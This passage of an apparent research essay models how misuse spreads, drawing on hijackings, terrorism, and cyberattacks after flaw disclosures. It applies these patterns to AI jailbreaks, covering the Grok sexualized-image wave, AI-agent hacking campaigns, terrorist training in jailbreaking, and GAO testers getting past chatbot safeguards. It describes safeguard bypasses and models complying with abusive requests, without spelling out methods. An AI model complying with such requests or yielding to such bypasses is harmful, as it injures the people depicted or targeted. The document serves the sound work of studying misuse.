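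Dugan and her coauthors examined 826 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1947 to 1985, using the characteristics of each to predict the number of days until the next. New attempts came sooner when the last three had been mostly successful and close together. The estimated relationship was about the same for the 265 attempts on flights from the United States, but it was not statistically significant with so few cases. The estimate was zero for the 123 terrorist hijackings.

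They also report that closely spaced attempts, whether or not they succeeded, were followed by a lower rate of hijacking attempts. But by the paper's own definitions, the result seems to be the opposite. The coefficient on days since the previous attempt is negative, so a longer gap goes with a lower rate. Neither result is strong evidence that one hijacking triggers another. Recent successes and short gaps were both common around 1970, when hijackings were frequent for many reasons, and the analysis adjusts only for a steady yearly trend and a few policy changes.

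The United States introduced metal detectors and armed police at airport checkpoints in early 1973. Hijackings of flights from American airports fell from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973, and Dugan and her coauthors estimate that the chance of success dropped from 30% to 5%. If each success triggers two attempts and failures trigger none, that drop alone cuts the branching ratio (the average number of new attempts each attempt triggers) from 0.6 to 0.1, and the average cluster shrinks from 2.5 attempts to 1.1. Defences would then prevent imitations as well as successes, even if they didn't deter the first attacker in each cluster.

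Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, estimated that without the new screening and a higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, on top of the 11 that occurred. His estimate can't show how many of those would have been imitations. Screening was also not the only change, because the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers.

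### Terrorist campaigns and the spread of a method

Terrorists often plan several attacks together, which makes attacks cluster even without imitation. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (Porter and White, 2012) separates joint planning from imitation, using attacks in Indonesia and Timor-Leste from 1994 to 2007. One part of the model gives the probability that a day has any attacks, which rises after earlier attack days and then fades. The other part gives the number of attacks on a day that has any.

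The early data show why this separation matters. From 1994 to 2000 there were 250 attacks on 158 days, including 36 on a single day. The variance-to-mean ratio of the daily counts is 7.2 with that day included and 2.4 without it. Estimating the branching ratio from overdispersion alone would give 0.63 with the day and 0.35 without it, although coordination could easily explain 36 attacks in a day.

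Porter and White found that attack days were also clustered, even after they allowed for the seasons and a long-term trend. But their trend was a smooth curve over seven years, so it could not capture a crisis lasting a few months, such as the violence around East Timor's vote for independence in 1999. A campaign of repeated attacks by one armed group would also look self-exciting. Keeping attacks out of the news would do little to stop such a campaign, because the group already knows about its own attacks.

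Vehicle ramming is a better case for studying imitation between strangers. Vehicles had been available for decades, but ramming attacks remained rare, with isolated cases in Taipei in 1964 and Prague in 1973. Miller and Hayward (2019), in *'I did my bit'*, describe the method's rise between 2015 and 2017 as imitation in the sense used by the sociologist Gabriel Tarde. They identify one wave in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in 2015 and another in Western Europe, North America and Australia. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy, ramming was the second most common method in Western attacks that killed at least four people between 2012 and 2022.

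A rival explanation is that Islamic State propaganda was a shared trigger for vehicle attacks. The Week's *Terror on wheels* dates their wider spread to 2016, after the group had urged its followers to use vehicles. Miller and Hayward object that the dates don't fit. According to the University of Kent's summary of their findings, most propaganda for the method appeared after high-profile attacks. The propagandists may have been responding to the same news as the attackers. Their messages could still have prompted later attacks, in which case the earlier attacks would have helped create a shared trigger.

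Hodgen and colleagues, who charted vehicle-ramming attacks worldwide from 2000 to 2025, suggest that successful attacks may cause a spike in later ones. This agrees with the evidence on hijackings, but the timing of attacks alone can't show that one caused another. Some of these attackers might also have attacked anyway, with a gun or a bomb, if ramming had not become common.

### What carries over to AI misuse

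Mass shootings in the United States and vehicle attacks need little skill. Many people could carry one out, but very few want to, so imitation must work mainly by spreading a motive or the idea of a method. A jailbreak instead gives capability to people who may have had the motive for years, so estimates from mass shootings are a poor guide to how many people will try a newly published jailbreak. They are more relevant to what happens after someone uses a jailbreak in an attack that shocks the public.

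Ransom hijackings are a closer parallel to fraud and extortion with AI, since many people want money and Cooper showed them a way to get it. For profitable misuse with well-publicized successes, the branching ratio could conceivably be as high as Holden's 0.85, though that estimate comes from an exceptional period. For rare, violent misuse, 0.2 to 0.3 seems a reasonable starting point. Both figures depend on people hearing about the attempts.

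The evidence suggests that successful attacks inspire the most imitation. If failed attempts inspire few others, good safeguards reduce imitation as well as the success rate. A jailbreak that makes attempts succeed more often would then also raise the branching ratio, even if people were no more inclined to imitate than before. Imitation and shared triggers such as jailbreaks would therefore reinforce each other.

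The delay before imitation matters for a developer who needs a month to fix a jailbreak. If people imitated a misuse attempt as quickly as they appear to imitate mass killings, about 88% of the attempts it triggered would come within four weeks. If the delays matched those Holden found for hijackings, and the effect faded exponentially, only 28% to 36% would come in that time.

Data on AI misuse itself would be better for estimating these numbers, but serious attempts are too rare. Even with 176 mass killings, the estimated range for the branching ratio was 0.12 to 0.56. With a dozen attempts, the range would be almost four times as wide, so it would be consistent with both no imitation and a burst that keeps growing.

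## Do disclosures and tool releases cause waves of cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are far more common than hijackings or mass killings, and many follow the publication of a software flaw, which closely resembles the publication of a jailbreak. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something the program should prevent. While the flaw is secret, only a few people can use it. Once someone publishes it, many people can attack any computer that runs the program, until the vendor writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. A jailbreak likewise starts as one person's secret, becomes usable by many people at once when it is public, and stops working when the developer fixes it.

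Software flaws are also much easier to study than jailbreaks. An international system called CVE gives each published flaw a number and a date, so researchers can date each disclosure independently of the attacks it may have triggered.

### Attacks before and after publication

The best-known comparison of attacks before and after a flaw is published dates from 2012. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find when malicious files exploiting known flaws first appeared. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before publication, for 312 days on average, but attacks using 15 of them had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

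The size of the increase is doubtful because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the files before publication but antivirus detections afterwards. Even if this mismatch inflated the largest increase a hundredfold, attacks on that flaw would still have risen a thousandfold. A bigger problem is that attackers had already found these 18 flaws worth using, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary flaws.

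In a recent case, a researcher privately reported React2Shell, a flaw in popular software for building websites, on 29 November 2025. The software's maintainers published the flaw with a patch on 3 December. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, monitored two blocks of unused internet addresses, which have no ordinary visitors. They found no attempts to exploit the flaw before publication and a rapid rise afterwards. Cloudflare reported in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) that the first attempts came within hours of publication.

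The security company GreyNoise runs sensors that record attacks across the internet. The counts below come from its *React2Shell Update* (2026) and *React2Shell exploitation consolidates* (2026). A session is one connection in which someone tries to exploit the React2Shell flaw.

| Date | Recorded activity |
|---|---|
| 3 to 8 December | 362 source addresses |
| Late December | Peak of more than 430,000 sessions in a day |
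| 3 December to 7 January | 8.1 million sessions from 8,163 source addresses |
| 26 January to 2 February | About 1.4 million sessions, 56% of them from two addresses |

This wave peaked about three weeks after publication, instead of jumping immediately and then fading as in the simplest model of a shared trigger. One reason may be that botnet operators, who control networks of hijacked devices, added the flaw to their automated tools only gradually. A new tool can thus set off a second rise after the disclosure. By the end of January, the average had fallen to about 200,000 sessions a day, or 90,000 without the two busiest addresses.

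The number of sessions is a poor measure of how many people were attacking. One person with an automated scanner can produce hundreds of thousands of sessions, and the December wave compromised only hundreds of systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Security researchers also scan the internet for vulnerable systems, and one of the most common labels in the early traffic GreyNoise recorded belonged to a scanner from Assetnote, a security company. Of the first 362 addresses, 210 sent nothing that could be analysed. The number of source addresses is probably a better measure, but one attacker can rent many addresses.

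### Separating disclosures from contagion

The absence of earlier attacks is strong evidence that publication set off the React2Shell wave. It doesn't show how many of the later attackers were reacting to the disclosure and how many to reports of other attacks. Boumezoued and colleagues estimated both effects together for cyberattacks in general, using the intensity

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{s_k<t}\gamma\,e^{-\beta(t-s_k)}+\sum_{t_i<t}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)} .$$

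The first sum is added to the basic Hawkes process. Publishing a flaw at time $s_k$ raises the intensity by $\gamma$, just as an attack at time $t_i$ raises it by $\alpha$. Both increases fade at the rate $\beta$. A flaw therefore directly triggers $\gamma/\beta$ attacks on average, and the branching ratio is still $\alpha/\beta$.

Leaving disclosed flaws out of the model inflates the estimated branching ratio, as leaving out any shared trigger does. If a flaw becomes public on Monday and five criminals use it on Tuesday, unaware of one another, a model with a constant background rate will count some of the attacks as responses to the others.

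In an extreme case of this, simulated by Boumezoued and colleagues, the estimated branching ratio was 1.04 when the true value was 0.71. Forty flaws a day become public in the simulation, and each directly triggers about 14 attacks. Over three days, the expected rate climbs from 5 attacks a day to about 900. A model fitted without the flaws can explain the climb only through a higher background rate and more contagion. The estimated background rate was 49 attacks a day instead of 5, but that was still not enough to explain the climb. With a branching ratio below 1, the rate would eventually level off, so the best fit had each attack triggering slightly more than one other on average. When the model included the flaws, the estimated branching ratio was 0.69.

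For real attacks, they used Hackmageddon, a database that Paolo Passeri started in 2011 to record significant, publicly reported cyberattacks. It lists 1,310 attacks for 2018 and 2,649 for 2022. The correlation between one month's count and the next is 0.91, which may mostly reflect this doubling rather than contagion. The researchers fitted the model to the 2,528 attacks of 2021, first without flaws and then with three increasingly long lists of them. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) covers published flaws in general, and the researchers kept those with a severity score above 5 out of 10.

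| Flaws in the model | Flaws published in 2021 | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61 |
| Flaws linked to attacks in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 |
| KEV | 175 | 0.56 |
| NVD, severity above 5 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

With the longest list, the share of attacks attributed to earlier attacks falls from 61% to 36%. The fitted values imply that another 29% were direct responses to newly published flaws and 35% were part of the constant background. The expected total is about seven attacks a day in every version, but the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 129 attacks when the model leaves out published flaws and 79 when it includes the NVD. An insurer who overestimates contagion would therefore be about right for an average year but set aside too much money for bad years.

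The NVD version also fits best. A standard test rejects the model with the Hackmageddon flaws, comes close to rejecting the one with KEV, and gives no reason to reject the one with the NVD.

Two results give reason to doubt the figure of 0.36, however. The flaws that attackers are known to have used should explain the most attacks, yet adding them to the model barely changes the branching ratio. Nearly all of the fall comes from adding thousands of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The model also attributes about 740 attacks in 2021 directly to new flaws, although Hackmageddon links attacks to only 128 of the flaws published that year.

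The fitted delays are also suspiciously short, averaging only 13 hours from the publication of a flaw, or from an earlier attack, to the attack it triggered. Automated attacks can be that fast, but many of the attacks in Hackmageddon have nothing to do with software flaws, and few fraudsters could copy a scheme overnight. A weekly cycle might explain part of the result. If fewer flaws are published and fewer attacks recorded at weekends, the model will count some of the extra weekday attacks as triggered by flaws. Part of the remaining contagion may be a single campaign against several targets, or a response to triggers that are on none of the lists, such as a password leak.

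The estimate without flaws is probably too high, but whether the true branching ratio for cyberattacks is nearer 0.1 or 0.5 remains unclear.

### A second phase in which defenders react

Boumezoued and colleagues also simulated what happens when defenders respond. From a chosen time $\ell$, newly published flaws no longer have any effect, and the intensity drops to

$$\lambda(\ell)=a_0\,\mu+a_1\bigl(\lambda(\ell^-)-\mu\bigr),$$

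where $\lambda(\ell^-)$ is the intensity just before the response. The factor $a_0$ lowers the background rate, for instance because staff become more careful with passwords. The factor $a_1$ lowers the leftover effect of past attacks and flaws, for instance because companies patch quickly. Attacks after $\ell$ can also trigger fewer others than before.

In their example, an insurer can help five clients a day during a ten-day emergency and starts to respond on the third day. Cutting the background rate by a third keeps the expected number of new attacks within this capacity. Faster patching, modeled as a lower $a_1$, makes little difference because, with the fitted values, the leftover effect already disappears within a day or two.

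Much of the improvement comes from assuming that new flaws no longer lead to more attacks. With the fitted values, this assumption alone would lower the long-run rate from seven attacks a day to fewer than four. A company can't stop others from publishing flaws, so it would have to patch each one before anyone used it. The researchers also did not fit this phase to data, since companies respond at different times. A flaw in the logging software Log4j has the most entries in Hackmageddon, but even for that flaw, 14 of the 30 entries name the victims only as "multiple organizations", and the database doesn't record when they patched.

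### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Recent figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to conflict. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security business Mandiant, puts the mean time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, which means that attacks often began before a patch existed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited, down from 120 days in 2025. Mandiant draws on break-ins it investigates, while VulnCheck also collects reports from many other sources. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also pull a mean below zero without moving the median much.

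Both figures depend on when exploitation began, which is usually unknown. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the dates for 3,756 exploited flaws back to their sources. Two thirds of these dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after attacks began. In a first version of their data, 40% of the dates were wrong because one collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. A falling median could therefore reflect faster cataloguing rather than faster exploitation.

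Attackers often exploit a flaw before it is published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw 884 flaws exploited in 2025, and that attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day of publication. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23%. For these flaws, publication can't have triggered the first attack, and in some cases the attack probably led to the publication, because defenders found the flaw while investigating a break-in. The model of Boumezoued and colleagues doesn't include this effect of attacks on disclosures, so it can count attacks just after publication as effects of the disclosure even if they belong to a campaign already under way.

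In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted about 200 flaws that were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months. If AI-assisted attackers are exploiting many more new flaws, these counts don't show it yet.

### Published exploit code

Researchers often publish an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw, to show that the flaw is real. This spares attackers from writing their own. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looked at severe flaws that attackers are known to have used and that have public exploits. The exploits appeared a median of 12 days after the flaws did. In a smaller sample of 33 flaws, the exploit was public a median of 22 days before the first published rule for detecting its use.

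Attackers use published exploit code. According to GreyNoise's *Weekly Intelligence Brief* (2025), the early React2Shell attacks still had the default settings of the published demonstration. The code probably enabled people who could not have written their own to attack, but it began to circulate so soon after the disclosure that nobody can separate its effect from the disclosure's.

Across all flaws, the effect of published exploit code looks much weaker. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. Attackers were first seen using about 420 of the 2025 flaws that year. Even if all 420 had exploit code, attackers were seen using only about 4% of the flaws that had it.

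Project Glasswing was close to an experiment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with others that had no access. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese firms. Relative to large firms outside China, the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. But the number of their flaws that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

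Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. If so, a new flaw may partly divert attackers from older ones instead of adding to the total. Similarly, when ten jailbreaks are already public, an eleventh may attract few additional attempts. Mosk's counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in exploited flaws, though they rule out a doubling. He also counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as React2Shell, so the number of attacks could have risen even if the number of exploited flaws did not.

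### Most disclosures cause no wave

By October 2026, attackers had used between 1.4% and 2.4% of the flaws published from January 2024 to March 2026, depending on the group of firms, according to Mosk. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a rate of 0.8% for severe flaws in 2025, though that was a sharp increase on earlier years. These figures exclude exploitation that nobody noticed, but it would have to be very common for attackers to have used more than a small share of published flaws.

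The average effect of a disclosure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular one. In the NVD version of the Hawkes model, every flaw adds the same expected number of attacks, about 0.04. If instead one flaw in 1,000 triggered about 41 attacks and the others none, the expected number of attacks in a year would be the same, but the variance-to-mean ratio of the yearly totals would rise from about 2.5 to 32. In 2021, about 18 flaws would each have triggered a wave of attacks, and more than 17,000 would have had no effect.

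If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, most will attract hardly any misuse attempts, and a few will account for nearly all of them. Twenty published jailbreaks without a surge would then be only weak evidence that the next one won't cause a surge, particularly if it works better than the others did.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A patch protects only the users who install it. React2Shell had a patch from the first day, but a month later attackers were still sending more than 300,000 sessions a day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Many users take far longer, and most of the attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied were still occurring when the study ended, according to antivirus detections.

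A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. If it knows how to stop a jailbreak, it can fix the model within hours or days. If it doesn't, it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The long tail of attacks on old software is therefore a poor basis for predicting how long attacks on hosted models will last. If React2Shell had been a jailbreak that the developer fixed within a week, it would have stopped working before the peak in late December.

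The first days after disclosure may be worse for jailbreaks, however. React's maintainers had four days' warning and released a patch when they disclosed the flaw, whereas people often post jailbreaks without telling the developer. A patch also usually removes the flaw, while a developer may block the published version of a jailbreak but miss a slight variation. On the other hand, attackers can study a patch to learn how to attack those who haven't installed it, and they have much less to study when an AI developer makes a change on its own servers.

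Automation also makes it hard to apply these numbers to AI misuse. A single attacker can try a software flaw on millions of computers with almost no extra effort, which is how a few thousand addresses produced 8.1 million sessions. Someone who uses a jailbreak to plan an attack or build a weapon is working on a single project, so the number of people who respond to a disclosure matters much more than the traffic they produce. Fraud is closer to the software case, because one person with a jailbroken model can write to thousands of victims.

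The comparison fails in the opposite direction for models whose weights anyone can download. A software fix reduces the number of targets as potential victims install it. The developer of a downloadable model can release a version with better safeguards, but it can't recall existing copies, and the attacker, who decides which version to run, has no reason to switch. A jailbreak that works today will work on the same copy for as long as the attacker keeps it.

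## What the record of AI misuse shows

The best-documented burst of AI misuse happened on the social network X around New Year 2026, and most participants needed no jailbreak. X users can address Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a public thread, where everyone can see its answer. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, people began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes replies under women's photos telling Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes.

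### The Grok wave

Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They estimate that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the share at about 65%, counting images of men and children as well. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, close to the 200,000 a day implied by the New York Times estimate.

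There were fewer misuse attempts than pictures, because one person could ask for dozens of pictures and some people were sexualizing photos of themselves. Indicator, an online publication, noted in January that adult content creators seemed to account for a sizeable part of the visible pictures.

Conger and her coauthors trace the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. His picture of himself harmed nobody, so the post was a shared trigger rather than a misuse attempt for others to imitate. It wasn't the only trigger, because the requests had begun earlier in late December. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Six of those eight days came before Musk's post, although many of the images may come from the last two. The new editing feature probably started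 the requests, and the post then brought them to a far larger audience.

People were also copying one another. Anyone reading a thread could see the request and the result, and The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that users coached each other on prompts. But someone who borrowed a stranger's wording may have got the idea itself from Musk.

We can't tell from the totals how much of the wave was imitation. The number of images rose fourteenfold. If there was no imitation before 31 December and the background rate stayed the same afterwards, each image would have had to inspire about 0.93 others on average (a branching ratio of 0.93) to produce that rise. If Musk's post raised the background rate sevenfold, a branching ratio of 0.5 would have been enough. If it raised the rate fourteenfold, the rise could have happened without any imitation.

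On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply. In the following week X blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Indicator had expected the trend to fade anyway. Because the first limit came only eight days after Musk's post, nobody can tell how quickly interest would have faded without it. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, so some users may have continued in private.

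Even this fairly quick response came after most of the damage. Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images in the first nine days. A safeguard repair that took a month, as in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, would have prevented none of them.

### The weeks after the wave

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured the misuse that remained. They collected a roughly random sample of two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and used a multimodal AI model to search the 50,041 usable ones in which Grok had made an image. They checked every flagged case by hand and confirmed 1,526 in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

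The confirmed cases were 3% of image conversations, compared with 41% to 65% of images during the wave. Part of the gap is because the January estimates included sexualized images that didn't show a real person or that nobody had explicitly asked for. Even so, the misuse seems to have fallen a great deal but not stopped.

Fontana and his coauthors found that the share was in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several, and slightly above 6% on one, with no single spike. These swings are larger than chance would usually produce. If requests were independent, the share would stay between roughly 2% and 4% on 95% of days, given about 1,350 image conversations a day.

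A few very active people could explain the difference. An average day had 41 cases, so one person with 40 sampled requests in a day could double that day's share. The nine most active users had about 34 cases each over the five weeks. Of the 839 users with at least one case, 170 had more than one, and they accounted for 56% of all cases.

One can compare these numbers with what would be expected if everyone had the same risk, as Greenwood and Yule did for munitions workers. About 20,000 people in the sample asked Grok for images. If all had been equally likely to ask for a sexualized one, about 55 would have had two or more cases, and almost certainly nobody would have had more than four. Lasting differences between users are the obvious explanation for the repetition, but the first success may also have encouraged people to try again. Some of the repetition also comes from users who keep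 adjusting one picture, which can produce several conversations in a single misuse attempt.

Either way, X could have prevented up to 45% of the cases in the sample by blocking each of these accounts after its first case, unless the users had opened new ones. There are no comparable figures for how many people took part in the January wave, so blocking repeat users might have prevented a much smaller share of cases then.

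### A way of attacking that spread among hackers

Hacking a company with AI takes more effort than asking for a picture. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did much of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) finds that this method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including spies, criminals and politically motivated individuals. A person chooses the targets and reviews the stolen data, while the agents look for weaknesses, break in and copy files.

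Ten months is slow compared with the Grok wave, but the report can't show whether attempts came in bursts during that time. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, and it doesn't count attempts. Choosing novel cases makes imitation especially hard to see, because such a report is likely to leave out criminals who use a method once it is no longer new.

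The spread could have several causes besides imitation. Agent frameworks that anyone can download are a shared trigger, since they provide much of the machinery that the attackers in the first campaign had to build. AI models also improved greatly between the two reports, and several groups may have independently noticed that agents had become good enough. Some attackers may have learned of the method from Anthropic's publication, but the case studies of the spies, criminals and hacktivists don't show it passing from one group to the next.

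A lone French-speaking hacktivist, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and a Russian-speaking criminal group all ran attacks using AI access keys stolen from other customers. This shared habit is equally hard to interpret, because stolen keys save money and hide the attacker's identity, so anyone might think of using them independently. The ShinyHunters affiliates had their own tools and routines but belonged to the same overall operation, so direct contact is a likely way the habit spread among them.

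The Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each. This counts as a single misuse attempt because one group was carrying out one plan, with no imitation involved. In a list of victims, however, the attacks would appear as a large cluster, and an analyst who fitted a self-exciting model to their dates would probably find strong contagion, as with the 36 attacks on one day in the Indonesian terrorism data.

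The same group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. These attempts show that some attackers will work to get a better model. This slightly supports the idea that new model releases could set off bursts, although the group was trying to steal early access, not saving a jailbreak for later.

### What criminals told each other about AI

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) read 163 conversations posted on 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. They conclude that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, with a small core of innovators and many who doubted it was worth using.

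News reached the forums easily. In January 2025 one member wrote that a new criminal chatbot was all over the news, but he couldn't find it and wondered whether it existed. In July another member posted a research paper on a new jailbreak that had come out the month before, so a published jailbreak can reach criminals within weeks. Dupont and his coauthors don't report whether anyone used that jailbreak, and the other conversations give reason to doubt that such news usually leads to attacks.

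Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the recorded themes, and doubts about the value of AI made up 8.8%. Members complained that AI wrote poor code, that companies monitored their conversations, and that many criminal AI products were scams. Such disappointment can weaken a later burst, because someone who paid for a worthless tool may ignore the next announcement.

The researchers use the sociologist Everett Rogers's diffusion theory, which builds on Tarde's ideas about imitation. A few innovators try something new, others follow once they can see the results, and adoption speeds up until most of the likely users have joined. The total number of users over time follows an S-shaped curve. The forums of early 2025 would be near the bottom of the curve, and Anthropic's cases from 2026 might be on the steep part.

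But steadily improving models can produce an S-shaped curve without imitation, if each criminal decides alone and adopts AI once it is good enough for his purposes. A burglar and a fraudster need different things from a tool, so they would start at different times even if neither influenced the other.

The forums are also an imperfect sample of what criminals do. Members may keep their best methods to themselves, and some are undercover analysts. The study left out discussions of sexual images, the kind of misuse where a burst is clearest. The researchers noted the date of every conversation but don't report how the number changed from month to month.

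### Teaching inside a terrorist group

The clearest case of people learning AI misuse from one another involves deliberate teaching. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the terrorist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of one faction said foreign jihadists repeatedly came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders in using AI. The trainers brought laptops and taught jailbreaking. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session.

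Former members of a rival faction also described training in how to use AI, given by different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks this knowledge travels along the same routes that have long carried weapons skills and drone expertise. News coverage seems to have played little part, so keeping attacks out of the news would not have stopped the spread.

This kind of transmission fits the basic self-exciting model poorly and is closer to a lasting increase in one group's background rate. No earlier misuse attempt by Boko Haram prompted the foreign trainers' visits, and the effect of those visits didn't fade within weeks. Both factions set up permanent units to question AI systems on behalf of commanders, while lower-ranking fighters generally had no access.

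Fixing a single jailbreak would probably reduce that rate only briefly. Trained members asked their outside contacts for help when a system refused a request and switched accounts when a company blocked one. The study has no data on how often they asked for harmful help, so it can't show whether the requests clustered after a training session or before an attack. It also didn't include tests of whether the members' methods work against the latest safeguards.

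### Violent attackers who used chatbots

Several people outside such groups have used chatbots before acts of public violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and that a 16-year-old who stabbed three classmates in Finland that May had spent months refining his plan with a chatbot. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

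There appears to be no public report that any of these people cited an earlier attacker's use of a chatbot. The Finnish attack resembled other misogynist attacks, so its perpetrator may well have imitated earlier attackers. But the resemblance was in motive and style of violence, which people copied long before chatbots existed.

The gaps between the first three attacks are about four and nine months. Imitation of mass killings seems to happen after an average delay of 13 days. If imitation of chatbot use were as fast, none of these attacks would be a likely response to the one before. But these are only the best-known cases. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organization that tracks extremists' use of the internet, had counted more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism or mass violence. They involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. We can't tell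 whether these cases came in bursts without the date of each one.

Even a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks would not have to come from imitation. As chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, more attackers will have used one, just as most attackers today have used a search engine. AI-assisted attacks could then increase while the total number of attacks stayed the same.

Chat records could help separate these explanations. If an attacker began asking a chatbot about explosives the day after reading about the Las Vegas case, that would be good evidence of influence, especially if he mentioned the case in the chat. Police and AI companies hold such records in some cases but rarely publish them in full.

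### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

No public case shows what happens when a serious jailbreak of a leading model stays usable for weeks. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found for Fable 5 might have become such a case, but Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, and restored access on 1 July.

Three days is too short a period to reveal a burst. Suppose the normal rate was one serious attempt a month and the bypass raised it to six. An analyst would then expect 0.6 attempts in three days, with a 55% chance of seeing none. Without a surge, the chance of seeing none would be 90%. Seeing no attempts would therefore hardly help the analyst decide whether there had been a surge.

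Anthropic's public statement about the bypass came on the day Fable 5 was suspended, so most people who heard of the bypass could not try it on the model. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The September report, which covers activity up to August, found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5. This is weak evidence against a delayed burst, because the fix had removed the main reason for one and the finding depends on Anthropic's ability to notice misuse of its own model.

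The bypass also gave attackers little that they couldn't get from other models, so those who knew this had no reason to wait for Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but outsiders can check it because most of those models are publicly available.

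People who read only the headlines might still have felt encouraged to attempt misuse, either with Anthropic's older models, which remained available, or with other companies' models. A rise in attempts on those models after 12 June would have been evidence that news about a jailbreak attracts attackers even when they can't use the jailbreak itself. Anthropic's account of the episode gives no figures for such attempts.

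The episode also shows a bias that will affect later records. The developer or the government will act sooner against a jailbreak that looks more dangerous, so the jailbreaks that stay open longest will mostly be ones that seemed minor, and those are the least likely to attract a burst of attempts. An analyst who averages over past jailbreaks will then underestimate how many attempts a dangerous one would attract if nobody stopped it.

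### Whether one more jailbreak makes a difference

Some evidence suggests that a new jailbreak should cause no burst, because attackers already have plenty of ways to get help. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the testers got past them with common techniques. Within 12 hours each platform had produced information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack.

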